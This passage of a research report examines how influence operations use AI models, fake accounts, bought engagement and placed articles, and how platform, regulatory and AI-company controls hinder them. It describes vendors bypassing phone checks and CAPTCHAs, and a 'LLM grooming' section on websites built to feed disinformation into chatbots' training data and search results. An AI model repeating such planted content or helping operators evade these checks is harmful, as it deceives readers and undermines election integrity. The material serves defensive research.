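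The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to do and which customers it had in mind, but weaker evidence of how well its system works. Companies tend to overstate what their products can do, and OpenAI couldn't find activity that matched the services Rybar's staff had pitched in Africa. The Hong Kong campaign took place two years before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show what today's models add. To judge the system's effect, researchers would need to identify its accounts and measure how many real people they reached. Kunst and colleagues treat the promotional material of GoLaxy and similar firms as evidence of what the firms claim, without assuming the claims are true.

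### When the same agent writes and spreads

Like any fake comment, an agent's reply to a post by another account in the same operation is both text and fake engagement. The Israeli firm that Meta caught had already automated such replies, although its software followed a fixed plan. For comments in operations like these, it makes little sense to separate the writing stage from the spreading stage.

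The controls remain separate, because an agent needs both a model to write with and an account to post from. If the model is hosted, its provider may see the swarm better than any platform can. The requests for the nurse, the farmer and the retired soldier all come from one customer, so the provider can see directly that the personas are connected, while a platform has to infer it from the accounts' behavior. Closing that customer's access would silence all the personas at once.

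An open-weight model removes that weak point at modest cost. Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran one on a single high-end processor, and it took 20 to 60 seconds to generate an hour of activity for their 100 simulated channels. Even at the slower speed, one processor could keep up with about 6,000 such channels. An operator can't produce accounts as easily, because each one needs a sign-up. When the platform removes an account, the operator also loses its followers, even if the model can quickly write posts for a replacement.

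Some campaigns recruit real people instead of using fake accounts. Kunst and colleagues call this "cyborg propaganda". A campaign sends its supporters an instruction through an app, a language model writes a different post for each of them in a style that suits them, and they publish the posts under their own names. Kunst and colleagues cite reporting that one such product, LogiVote, has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Audiences don't know that the posts share a source, but each account belongs to the person it claims to, so a detector of fake accounts would be right to pass them all. A detector that compares the meaning of posts might flag the campaign, but it would have to separate these supporters from people who simply agree with each other, and mistakes would suppress ordinary political speech.

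## How much do account checks, fake-engagement removal and ranking changes hinder an operation?

Finding a fake account hurts an operator only if the account is hard to replace. A platform can make new accounts more expensive, remove them sooner, or give their activity less weight. Researchers have measured the first two by tracking the prices of fake accounts and by buying fake engagement to see how long it stays online.

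### Getting past a phone check

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone, which should tie each account to a number that somebody pays for. Vendors get around this with SIM farms, which use thousands of SIM cards to receive codes for customers. One card can receive codes from hundreds of platforms, so each account costs little.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, introduced in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), tracks the daily price of these codes for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. In the year to July 2025, a code cost an average of 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X or Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely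 trivial".

Telegram and WhatsApp accounts probably cost more because other users can see the country code of an account's phone number. An operator who wants to pass as Brazilian there needs a Brazilian number, whereas few readers will notice that a Facebook account posting about American elections was registered in Russia. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12 percent for Telegram accounts and 15 percent for WhatsApp accounts. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence operations caused the increase, though the price data don't show who bought the accounts.

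The price of a verification code also depends on national rules. Across all platforms, a code sent to a Japanese number averaged $4.93 and one sent to an Australian number $3.24, against 26 cents for the United States, 10 cents for Britain and 8 cents for Russia. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices to expensive SIM cards and photo ID requirements. But strict rules in one country have little effect when a platform accepts numbers from anywhere. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors had stopped selling Russian numbers by September 2025 but still sold numbers from other countries.

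Platforms can also reject suspicious phone numbers. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21 percent of attempts succeeded with numbers from one large vendor and more than 90 percent with numbers from another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Cheap virtual numbers often carry data that identifies them as bulk business lines, and many platforms block them. A physical SIM card from an ordinary phone company is much harder to tell from a real customer's.

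Some platforms make automated registration harder than others. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), written for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, describes a program that signed up for accounts using purchased phone codes and email addresses. It worked on TikTok and YouTube without having to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop software. X and Instagram used CAPTCHAs, but a paid service could solve them. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts immediately.

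### A budget for 1,000 accounts

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also collected prices for ready-made accounts on three markets in 2025. Separately, they bought fake engagement, identified 30,011 accounts that delivered it, and checked five weeks later how many the platforms had removed. These figures give a rough budget for a contractor who wants 1,000 accounts still working after five weeks. The contractor would need to buy 1,000 divided by the share that survive, at the market price.

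| Platform | Price of 1,000 accounts | Removed after five weeks | Accounts to buy for 1,000 survivors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | €8 | 22 percent | 1,282 | €10 |
| X | €13 | 82 percent | 5,556 | €72 |
| TikTok | €72 | 4 percent | 1,042 | €75 |
| Facebook | €86 | 39 percent | 1,639 | €141 |
| YouTube | €67 | 55 percent | 2,222 | €149 |
| Bluesky | €116 | 55 percent | 2,222 | €258 |
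| VKontakte | €715 | 96 percent | 25,000 | €17,875 |

Strict removal on X makes each surviving account more than five times as expensive, but the total is still only €72. Only on the Russian network VKontakte would accounts be a serious expense for a small firm, and even there the cost is small compared with the $600,000 a year that Rybar's staff put on one project. Some ready-made accounts cost less than the average phone code for the same platform, presumably because sellers use the cheapest numbers or register accounts another way.

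The budget is approximate. The removal rates come from accounts that sell engagement in bulk, which are probably easier to catch than an inconspicuous persona. The totals also leave out the cost of internet connections that hide the operator's location and the wages of whoever runs the accounts.

The omission of the audience matters more. The network in France and Spain that Meta removed in 2026 had 8 Facebook accounts, 6 Instagram accounts and 24 Pages. At these market prices, replacing the 14 accounts would cost less than one euro, and any account can create new Pages. But the operators spent about $21,400 on advertisements while gathering 184,200 Page followers. Winning those followers back at the same rate would cost as much again and take time. A takedown therefore does the most damage to operations that have built an audience, and almost none to those without followers.

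### How long bought likes stay online

The Riga center has repeated its test of fake engagement since 2019. Between September and November 2025, its researchers published 126 nonpolitical posts on seven platforms from 28 accounts they had created. They then bought engagement from ten vendors, who delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares. The table shows the percentage of this engagement still online four weeks after purchase.

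| Platform | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 83 | 82 | 62 | 43 |
| YouTube | 92 | 90 | 79 | 56 |
| VKontakte | 100 | 100 | 99 | 70 |
| Facebook | 99 | 99 | 93 | 79 |
| Instagram | 96 | 100 | 99 | 84 |
| TikTok | 85 | 97 | 100 | 68 or 83 (the researchers give both) |
| Bluesky | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 100 |

Platforms got much better at removing fake engagement in 2025, but only X removed more than half of it. Platforms also removed more of the accounts behind it, an average of 50 percent in 2025, up from 13 percent in 2024. Without VKontakte, the 2025 average would be 43 percent.

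Removing an account does not always remove the engagement it produced. VKontakte deleted 96 percent of the accounts but left 70 percent of the engagement in place, and Bluesky deleted 55 percent of the accounts and none of the engagement. The remaining engagement inflates the counts on posts, which could still mislead readers.

Four weeks is also too late to protect the ranking, since software may decide within hours whether to show a post more widely. Delivery speed is a better measure of early defenses. About 96 percent of the engagement the researchers ordered in 2024 arrived within 72 hours, compared with 76.5 percent in 2025. They see the slowdown as a sign that platforms are catching more fake engagement. Vendors may also be spacing out deliveries to look natural, which would still help the platforms by reducing a post's early boost. On TikTok and Instagram, however, most of the engagement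 still arrived within two days.

User reports helped little. The researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, and five days later no platform had removed more than a quarter of them. X had removed 2.5 percent. In *Falling Behind*, NATO StratCom COE's first test, more than 95 percent of reported accounts were still active after three weeks. In 2025, TikTok removed the fake engagement from posts that the researchers sent it directly, so it evidently could recognize the activity once somebody pointed it out. It left the fake engagement on the other posts.

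Fake engagement is also cheap. Ten euros bought 156,000 views on X. Advertisements cost about ten times as much per view, but the platform shows them to actual users. The researchers bought ready-made advertising accounts for Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube, set one up themselves on X, and got 206,234 views for €130. An operator who wants readers rather than a high view count should prefer advertisements, so checks on advertisers matter as much as purges of fake likes.

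### Posting limits and discounted likes

A posting limit forces an operator to spread the work over more accounts. If a contractor wants 1,000 comments a day, a limit of 50 comments per account requires 20 accounts, and a limit of five requires 200. The extra 180 Facebook accounts cost about €15 at market prices. The limit hinders the operator more by making detection easier, because investigators can compare 19,900 pairs of accounts instead of 190. A very low limit would also cut off people who comment live on a football match or an election night.

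Ranking software can give a doubtful like or share less weight instead of deleting it. In the earlier example, the contractor's post had 20 real shares and needed about 55 fake ones to reach a larger audience. If the software counted each share from a doubtful account as a fifth of a share, the contractor would need about 275. The operator isn't notified of the change, which makes it harder to learn which accounts the platform has flagged.

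Wrongly discounting a user's likes to a fifth of their normal weight also does less harm than wrongly removing the account. But users can't appeal a decision they don't know about. If the software distrusts new accounts with few followers, posts popular among recent immigrants could rank lower without those users learning why. No platform has published data showing how much such discounting reduces an operation's reach.

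### Location labels and proof of a real person

In late 2025, X began to show which country an account comes from. This label can expose an account that claims to be in Texas but posts from another continent. The Cambridge researchers recommend such labels but note that many vendors they studied already sell ways around them. Even so, judging by the prices of fake accounts on Telegram and WhatsApp, fake X accounts might cost closer to a dollar each than ten cents if labels forced operators to buy local phone numbers and connections. Labels can also mislead people about real users who are traveling or hiding their location for safety.

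Platforms could instead require proof that a real person holds the account, most simply an identity document. VKontakte requires government-run identity checks for advertising, which is why the Riga researchers left it out of their advertising test. A less intrusive option is a credential from an organization that checks once that the applicant is a real person and has no other credential. The platform could confirm that the credential is valid without learning whose it is. An operator would then need a different person for each account.

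But people can sell or lend such credentials. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a wholesale shop with a category of TikTok accounts marked as having passed China's real-name check. Proof of identity therefore raises the price of a fake account without ending the trade, and it is most effective where each person can have only one credential.

### Doppelganger after four years of takedowns

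Few operations have faced as many takedowns as Doppelganger. Meta first reported it in 2022 and attributed it to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company. In 2023 and 2024 the operation's advertisements sent readers through a chain of web addresses to the operators' sites, and filters hid the destination from visitors outside the target country. By late 2024 the operators had switched to image advertisements with a little text and no link, and they made no effort to gain followers. Meta calls this campaign "memes to nowhere" and reported in August 2026 that its systems usually block the advertisements before anyone sees them.

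Activity on Meta's platforms stopped in late January 2026 for more than a month. It resumed in March with advertisements aimed at Hungary, which had an election coming, and in late May went back to France and Germany. Meanwhile the Social Design Agency and ANO Dialog, a Russian organization founded by Moscow's city government, had started several smaller campaigns:

- One promoted two fake news websites to readers in the European Union and Ukraine. It used the redirecting advertisements of 2023 and 2024 and had about 1,300 Page followers.
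- Another backed a party in Armenia's June 2026 election and also targeted Armenians living in Germany, France and the United States. Its AI-generated personas had videos that matched their profile photos. Its Pages had about 9,600 followers and its Instagram accounts about 10,400.
- A third invented a research institute that polled Moldovans with leading questions, then ran advertisements presenting the answers as statistics. In the United States, it promoted favorable articles about the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev and surveyed Americans on whether they viewed him positively. It had about 8,900 followers across Pages and Instagram.

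Together these campaigns had at most about 30,200 followers, a sixth of what the French and Spanish network had on its Pages alone. Meta argues that constant pressure forces the operators to keep changing, which lowers the quality and reach of their output. The older campaign fits that argument, since its advertisements without links couldn't send anyone to a website, and Meta blocked most of them.

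The newer campaigns fit this pattern less well because they were more careful than the memes, with local brands, consistent personas and a way of measuring public opinion. The operators may have learned from takedowns that volume was not working, or the Russian agencies may have wanted to try new AI tools regardless. Meta also can't explain the pause in January, and it reports no total for what Doppelganger spent on advertisements or how many people saw them. Its report doesn't cover the operation's results on other platforms, where the operation also tries to place its material. Meta writes that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them".

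### Old, borrowed and stolen accounts

Platforms trust old accounts more than new ones, so operators and vendors prepare accounts in advance. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that had been mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to be sold once they had aged. Meta described them as part of the supply chain for fraud, but an influence operation could buy from the same stock. A Russian network aimed at Hungary used Pages that had posted genuine news for months before its operators renamed them all at once and began running undeclared political advertisements. The network had spent $1,400 on advertisements and had about 15,200 followers when Meta removed it.

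Operators can also rent or steal accounts that real people made. These accounts have already passed every sign-up check and may have real friends who trust them. Meta found that one Russian network with 64,600 Page followers used both fake and stolen accounts to run its Pages. Stricter sign-up rules would have stopped only some of those accounts. To catch the rest, platforms have to watch for changes in behavior, such as a login from a new country or a sudden interest in foreign politics. They should also return stolen accounts to their owners.

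An operator can move to a platform with weaker controls, too. Most of the networks Meta described in August 2026 also used other platforms, such as TikTok, X, YouTube or Telegram. Moving is less attractive if the new platform is small, because the operator leaves an audience behind. Instagram is a bigger problem than Bluesky because it has far more users, and in the Riga tests it had the cheapest accounts and 84 percent of the fake engagement stayed up.

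### Real users, dissidents and reporting tools

The most common objection is that platforms will remove real people's accounts, because even accurate detectors flag many of them. A platform could ask each flagged account for a phone code instead of banning it, which would take a real user a minute. But an operator could also restore a fake account this way for about ten cents. Banning protects other users better but does more harm when the account is real. A reasonable compromise is to ask for a code first and have a person review each account before the platform bans it, though human review is expensive.

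Mandatory identity checks endanger people who need to stay anonymous. In a country where buying a SIM card requires photo ID, even confirming an account with a phone code can lead the authorities to a critic. Voluntary verification can help dissidents who write under their real names, such as Hui Bo, whom other accounts impersonated on Bluesky. Platforms could limit strict checks to the activities with the most reach, such as buying political advertisements or running a Page with a large following. Dissidents could then still post and comment anonymously, but those who run popular anonymous Pages would have to identify themselves.

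Operators can also turn reporting tools against critics, as Chinese operators claimed to have done to Hui Bo. A platform that responds to the number of reports favors whoever can organize the most. Giving more weight to people whose past reports were accurate would help, as would checking whether the people filing reports are coordinating.

Platforms also have reasons to enforce weakly. Sign-up checks annoy real users, and removing fake accounts lowers the user numbers that companies report. Money from influence operations is a weaker motive. Meta described nine other networks in August 2026, and the five with listed spending had paid a total of about $56,900 for advertisements, a tiny sum for Meta. A company may still gain from looser advertising rules that admit many more scammers than propagandists.

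Outsiders can't easily check how well platforms enforce their rules. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that X had published no enforcement report for the period of their test. Meta reported removals of fake accounts on Facebook but not on Instagram, and YouTube and Bluesky published only partial figures. TikTok published the most and was the only company to answer the researchers' questions. Yet X removed a larger share of fake engagement than any other platform, while TikTok removed only 4 percent of the accounts. Detailed reports therefore don't prove strong enforcement, and independent tests are needed to measure it.

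### Europe's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The wording that covers influence operations, quoted in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, includes "inauthentic use or automated exploitation" of the service. *Article 35* lists ways to reduce the risks, such as changing recommendation software and limiting manipulative use. Platforms can choose among these measures, so the law doesn't require any particular purge or account check.

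The European Commission, which enforces these rules, issued its first fine under the act on December 5, 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three violations: X's paid blue checkmark deceived users, its public ad database was inadequate, and it did not give researchers proper access to public data. The Commission objected to the checkmark because anyone could buy it without a meaningful identity check. The act does not require platforms to verify users, but it forbids misleading claims that they have, according to the Polish regulator UKE in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025).

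That decision concerned deceptive design and transparency, and did not establish whether X had done enough against fake accounts. X has since changed the checkmark's label from "verified" to "premium", according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). A broader investigation that the Commission opened in 2023 was still unfinished in July 2026.

X's remedies may still help, because researchers with better data could find networks that X misses. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised eligible researchers free access to public data and agreed to stop using its terms to prohibit them from collecting it. X has six months to make the changes, and an independent audit will follow. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, considered the plan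 insufficient, mainly because of the audit. X is also challenging the fine in court, and ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reported that the US Justice Department joined the case on X's side in September 2026.

The Commission's case against TikTok, which began after the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024, is closer to the problem of influence operations. The Commission is investigating whether TikTok did enough to stop coordinated fake activity from manipulating its recommendation software (SCL, *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*). TikTok had reported a network of 27,217 accounts run through a seller of fake engagement (Romania Insider, *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections*). In October 2026 the Commission was still asking the company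 for evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026), which puts the maximum fine at 6 percent of turnover. The Commission made a preliminary finding against TikTok's recommendations in November 2026, but it concerned feeds that lead users into harmful "rabbit holes", not fake engagement.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, doubts that the Commission will do better on contested content if it can't enforce the act against AI-generated sexual images of children. Content from influence operations is contested, and American officials already call the act censorship. In a case about fake accounts, the Commission can at least prove that a network deceived people without judging its political views. But a two-year investigation would end too late to protect the election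 that prompted it. The Commission is preparing a protocol for responding faster to major incidents of information manipulation, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

### The American rule on fake followers

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) bans buying and selling fake indicators of social media influence. These include followers, views, likes, shares and comments, as the law firm BCLP explains in *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Fake Indicators*. The ban applies if the buyer or seller knew or should have known that the indicators were fake, and if someone could use them to misrepresent their influence for a commercial purpose.

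The rule's commercial condition limits its use against influence operations. A contractor who buys likes for a post opposing a military base is not trying to sell anything. Vendors are more exposed to the rule because the likes they sell to a political client could also promote a shop. Shutting down vendors would make fake engagement harder to buy for everyone, including influence operations.

Enforcement of the FTC's Consumer Review Rule has been light. On December 22, 2025, the agency announced warning letters to ten companies, as *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule* (2025) reports. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* describes the letters as the agency's first public enforcement of the rule and puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit, which traced payments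 for the Riga study, estimated that one Russia-based vendor received about $265,000 in cryptocurrency over two years. Three maximum penalties would exceed that vendor's receipts for a year, but the FTC has little chance of collecting them in Russia.

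## What reaches readers past both kinds of control?

No social media platform checks who sends an article to a newspaper by email. Influence operations used this route before they had ChatGPT. Graphika's *Umbrae Ex Machina* (2026), produced with the nonprofit Code for Africa, identifies 44 probable fake reporters and experts who have promoted Russian interests in African media since 2021. Their articles and quotes appeared on 138 websites, and real journalists quoted some of the experts. According to CJID's *Beyond Bots*, a middleman usually offers prewritten articles, mostly over WhatsApp, to local outlets that can't afford to check them.

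### Seven freelance writers who did not exist

Bogus Bylines is OpenAI's name for the Iranian campaign that placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Its seven invented authors mostly posed as American freelancers. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the operators gave ChatGPT an English draft and asked how well it met a particular outlet's submission guidelines. They approved its suggested changes, then asked for a covering email to the editor. ChatGPT also wrote a biography for one author, Michael Harrison, who had accounts on Medium, X and Facebook. An editor who searched for his name would have found earlier articles and matching profiles.

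One column reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, under the name Ervin B. Hoskins. The publisher, David Adlerstein, received it from PeaceVoice, an organization that had supplied the paper with material for years. He found the column thoughtful and didn't check the author because he trusted PeaceVoice, which had been deceived too. Other outlets were easier to get into. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that one persona posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff don't review posts before publication. The Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, published at least 21 articles by four of the authors.

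Fact-checking would not have caught all of these articles. As Mina points out, an article could contain a legitimate criticism of American policy and still deceive readers about who was making it.

The same operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the comments drew few likes, views or replies.

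This is one of the few cases where better writing seems to have helped an operation get published. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the operators language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago. If the model had refused, the operators might have placed fewer articles. But honest freelancers also ask chatbots to polish opinion pieces about a war, so the model had little reason to refuse. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026 at a rate of about six a month, which is too few for any usage cap to catch and few enough for a hired editor to handle.

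### Dr Manuel Godsin

In February 2026, OpenAI described a Russian-origin operation it called No Bell, whose main author was Dr Manuel Godsin. He supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway, but OpenAI found no trace of him there, and his photograph matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. One article proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user told ChatGPT was meant to antagonize Donald Trump's team.

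Code for Africa then traced where the articles had been published, and the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, which had also published Godsin, reported the findings. According to Vanguard's *AI ‘expert’ exposed* (2026), 42 of his articles appeared 77 times on at least 27 websites in eight African countries. Sites connected to Independent Media, one of South Africa's largest media groups, accounted for 45 of the 77 appearances. Microsoft's news portal MSN carried at least nine of the articles through its arrangement with that group.

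The operation did far worse on Facebook. One of its Pages had about 3,000 followers, and three newer ones had almost none. Meta removed 37 accounts and 29 Pages, but the removals did not affect the articles.

One Godsin article claimed that the United States was secretly sending aid to Orania, a South African town open only to Afrikaners. It appeared in print and online on September 25, 2025. The publisher retracted it eight days later, but the story had already spread. A YouTube channel with nearly two million subscribers presented it as fact, and the video then circulated on Nairaland, a large Nigerian forum.

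Some outlets shared responsibility for what they published. Earlier investigations had flagged 13 of the 27 websites for spreading state-backed narratives. Another site, The South African, ran a Godsin article as partner content under the name of its own campaign manager, and promised tighter control of paid material after Code for Africa exposed it. Better detection of fake authors won't stop an outlet from selling space without asking who is buying.

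### An alleged cult leader in Argentina

The Trolling Stone operation, also from February 2026, defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its users were in several countries, and one, in Pakistan, worked for hire. They used ChatGPT to write general news for six Facebook Pages that posed as Argentine outlets, and to translate articles about Rudnev from Russian into Argentine Spanish. Regional news sites published some of the articles, though OpenAI could not establish how the operators submitted them or why editors accepted them.

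The operation used its articles and comments together. After *Rolling Stone*'s Argentine edition called Rudnev an "extravagant guru", the operation's accounts commented on the magazine's music posts to complain and linked to a rebuttal on outside websites. A Russian-speaking member of the operation had edited that rebuttal with ChatGPT the day before it came out. A comment that cites an article looks better informed than one that only complains, so a placed article can help an operation even if few people find it on their own.

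### Fronts with real people inside

Dark Clark, a Russian operation aimed at Latin America, needed AI much less. Its operators appear to have controlled a body called the Social Research Center through an invented director, "Mia Clark". The center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It hired local researchers, who did interviews and wrote reports without knowing that they worked for Russians. Limits on AI text generation can't stop people from writing such reports in good faith. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that the center produced more than 60 articles, many with original research.

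The operators used ChatGPT mainly for reports to their superior, and less for forgeries such as fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes one fake recording that circulated during protests in Bolivia in May 2026. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial.

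The operation earned its Category Five rating with a stunt that took little more than an email. The operators reported that they had posed as the education authority for Lima, Peru, and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, who led a nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that a school had held one such event. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera. No AI company or platform could have done much about a short email, but a school could have stopped the hoax by calling the education authority.

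The International Burke Institute also tried to look credible, but it copied work instead of hiring researchers. Its centerpiece was a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. The site listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts, along with scholars who had died before the institute existed. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no connection with it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the institute also claimed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it.

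Some of the institute's representatives may have been real people. OpenAI found evidence of a few people in Israel who appeared to have represented it at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine their relationship to the operators. Two days after OpenAI announced its bans, the website was still online, and its owners had corrected the author credit on one article that OpenAI had used as an example.

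### What each control would have changed

| Operation | A refusal or ban at the AI company | A purge of fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Bogus Bylines | Rougher English and weaker pitches, until the operators found another model or an editor | Removes the comments and the authors' profiles, but no articles |
| No Bell | A short delay, since the user was already trying Google's Gemini | Removes Facebook Pages with few followers |
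| Trolling Stone | Slower translation and fewer comments | Removes Pages and comments that few people saw |
| Dark Clark | Fewer forged documents and audio scripts, but the same staff research and the same email to schools | Removes accounts that spread the recordings, after people had heard them |
| International Burke Institute | Fewer promotional posts | Removes social media accounts with few followers, but not the website |

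Monitoring did more than either refusals or purges. Dark Clark's operators wrote reports in ChatGPT, and without those reports investigators would have had to connect a research center, a school event in Lima and a recording in Bolivia using only outside evidence.

### Does a placed article reach more people?

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. According to Bot Mutiny, the company concluded from them that operations whose content appears in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts. If that is right, amplification controls are worst at stopping the operations that reach furthest.

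The Breakout Scale can't test this claim, because media pickup raises an operation's category by definition, whether or not anyone reads the articles. Trolling Stone and No Bell both received ratings at the low end of Category Four based only on their articles.

A test would need to count readers, and nobody has published such a count for these articles. One outlet that carried Bogus Bylines had nearly two million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew few comments or reactions. If 500 people read each of the roughly 100 articles, that would make 50,000 readings, a third of the views of the top tweet from Fish Food, which OpenAI put in Category Three. Someone who finishes an article probably changes their views more than someone who scrolls past a tweet, so the articles might still have changed more minds, but we can't tell without readership figures.

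The operators' own figures are no substitute. OpenAI found that Dark Clark's staff took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

Bogus Bylines gives the fairest comparison, since the same operators used the same model to write both articles and comments about the same war. The articles passed through outlets with real readers, while the comments depended on accounts that hardly anyone followed. Dark Clark adds evidence that doesn't come from its operators' reports, including press coverage in two countries, fact-checks and official denials. These reactions are good evidence that the stories spread, though a denial also exposes new people to the rumor. The reaction of a far-right Polish politician is weaker evidence that the stories changed minds, because the politician probably needed little persuading about Bandera.

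OpenAI's finding is therefore plausible, but the size of the advantage is unknown. Operations that can satisfy an editor may also be more skilled in other ways.

### Buying coverage

Some operators offer outlets money to publish their articles instead of relying on a convincing author. Leaked Russian documents, 76 in all, describe the work in Argentina of the Company, a network that succeeded parts of the Wagner Group and has links to Russian foreign intelligence. According to MercoPress (2026), the documents record more than 250 articles in at least 23 Argentine outlets between June and October 2024, at $350 to $3,100 each. The aim was to discredit President Javier Milei. Forbidden Stories' *Ghost Journalists, Cash and Kremlin Scripts* reports that journalists identified at least four fake bylines.

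The budget was about $280,300, or roughly $1,100 an article. At the prices the Riga researchers paid for advertisements a year later, $1,100 would have bought about 1.6 million views. If the Company paid that much, it was paying for the standing of a news outlet, because it could have bought views for far less. But openDemocracy could not verify that any payment was made or who received it, and noted that the agents may have inflated the prices they gave their superiors.

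The same documents list 50 Instagram, X and YouTube accounts, belonging to influencers and media outlets, that appear to have received money. *Putin's dictatorship paid for 250 articles in the media* also mentions four payments of $4,000 each. Being listed does not prove that an account's owner took the money, let alone knew where it came from.

In the best-documented influencer case, the US Justice Department charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT in September 2024 with secretly putting nearly $10 million into a Tennessee media company that published videos by well-known right-wing commentators. According to the indictment, two of the commentators were led to believe that the project's backer was a wealthy European investor, who did not exist. The company had posted nearly 2,000 videos, with more than 16 million views on YouTube, at a cost of as much as 60 cents a view,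 hundreds of times what an advertisement costs. The money was meant to reach the large audiences that already trusted the commentators. Because the commentators also had strong views, it is hard to tell which videos would not have existed without the money.

Neither control has much effect here, because the accounts belong to real people and the influencers write their own scripts. Platforms can require users to disclose paid content, but influencers can disclose only the sponsors they know about. The YouTube channel that repeated the Orania story may have had no sponsor, and whoever ran it may simply have believed a newspaper.

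### Websites written for chatbots

Chatbots that search the web have opened another route. The Pravda network consists of roughly 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. Its sites attract few human visitors, and the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit in Washington, proposed a year later that they might be meant for the software that collects text for AI models. It called the tactic "LLM grooming" and estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles a year.

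The sites could influence a chatbot if developers include their articles in its training data, or if the chatbot finds the articles when it searches the web to answer a question. The second is easier to achieve. If someone asks about an invented scandal that no reputable outlet has covered, the only pages that mention it may be the sites' own.

Two studies from 2025 disagree about how often this works. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers. It tested each story with a neutral question, a prompt that assumed the story was true, and a prompt that imitated someone trying to produce disinformation. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, tested four chatbots and found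 that 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites. The references came mainly in answers to questions on which reliable sources had published little. The researchers concluded that a shortage of good information caused this, and that deliberate manipulation of the models was not needed to explain it.

The two studies' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. NewsGuard chose stories that the network was known to push and often asked loaded questions about them, so it measured something close to the worst case. Neither study measured how many people ask chatbots such questions, which determines the network's reach. AI companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the rates may be quite different now.

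Refusals can't stop this route because the network mostly copies and translates existing articles, and removing fake accounts can't because the sites don't need any. But an AI company whose chatbot searches the web decides which sources to use and how prominently to cite them, much as a platform ranks posts, so its source checks work as an amplification control. It could exclude known networks from its search results, count a hundred copies of one article as one source, and tell the user when it finds no reliable coverage of a claim. A list of banned sites would not have caught Godsin, however, since his articles were on MSN and South African newspaper sites.

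### Checks by editors, and warnings between them

Editors could have exposed several of the invented authors in a few minutes. Location information on some of Hoskins's social media accounts pointed to Iran, although he claimed in his biography to be American. The University of Oslo, where Godsin claimed a master's degree in international crisis management, told Code for Africa that it offers no such program and had no record of him. A video call would also catch many impostors, though less reliably than it once did, because software can now swap faces live. One ChatGPT user whom OpenAI banned in February 2026 had asked how to install such software.

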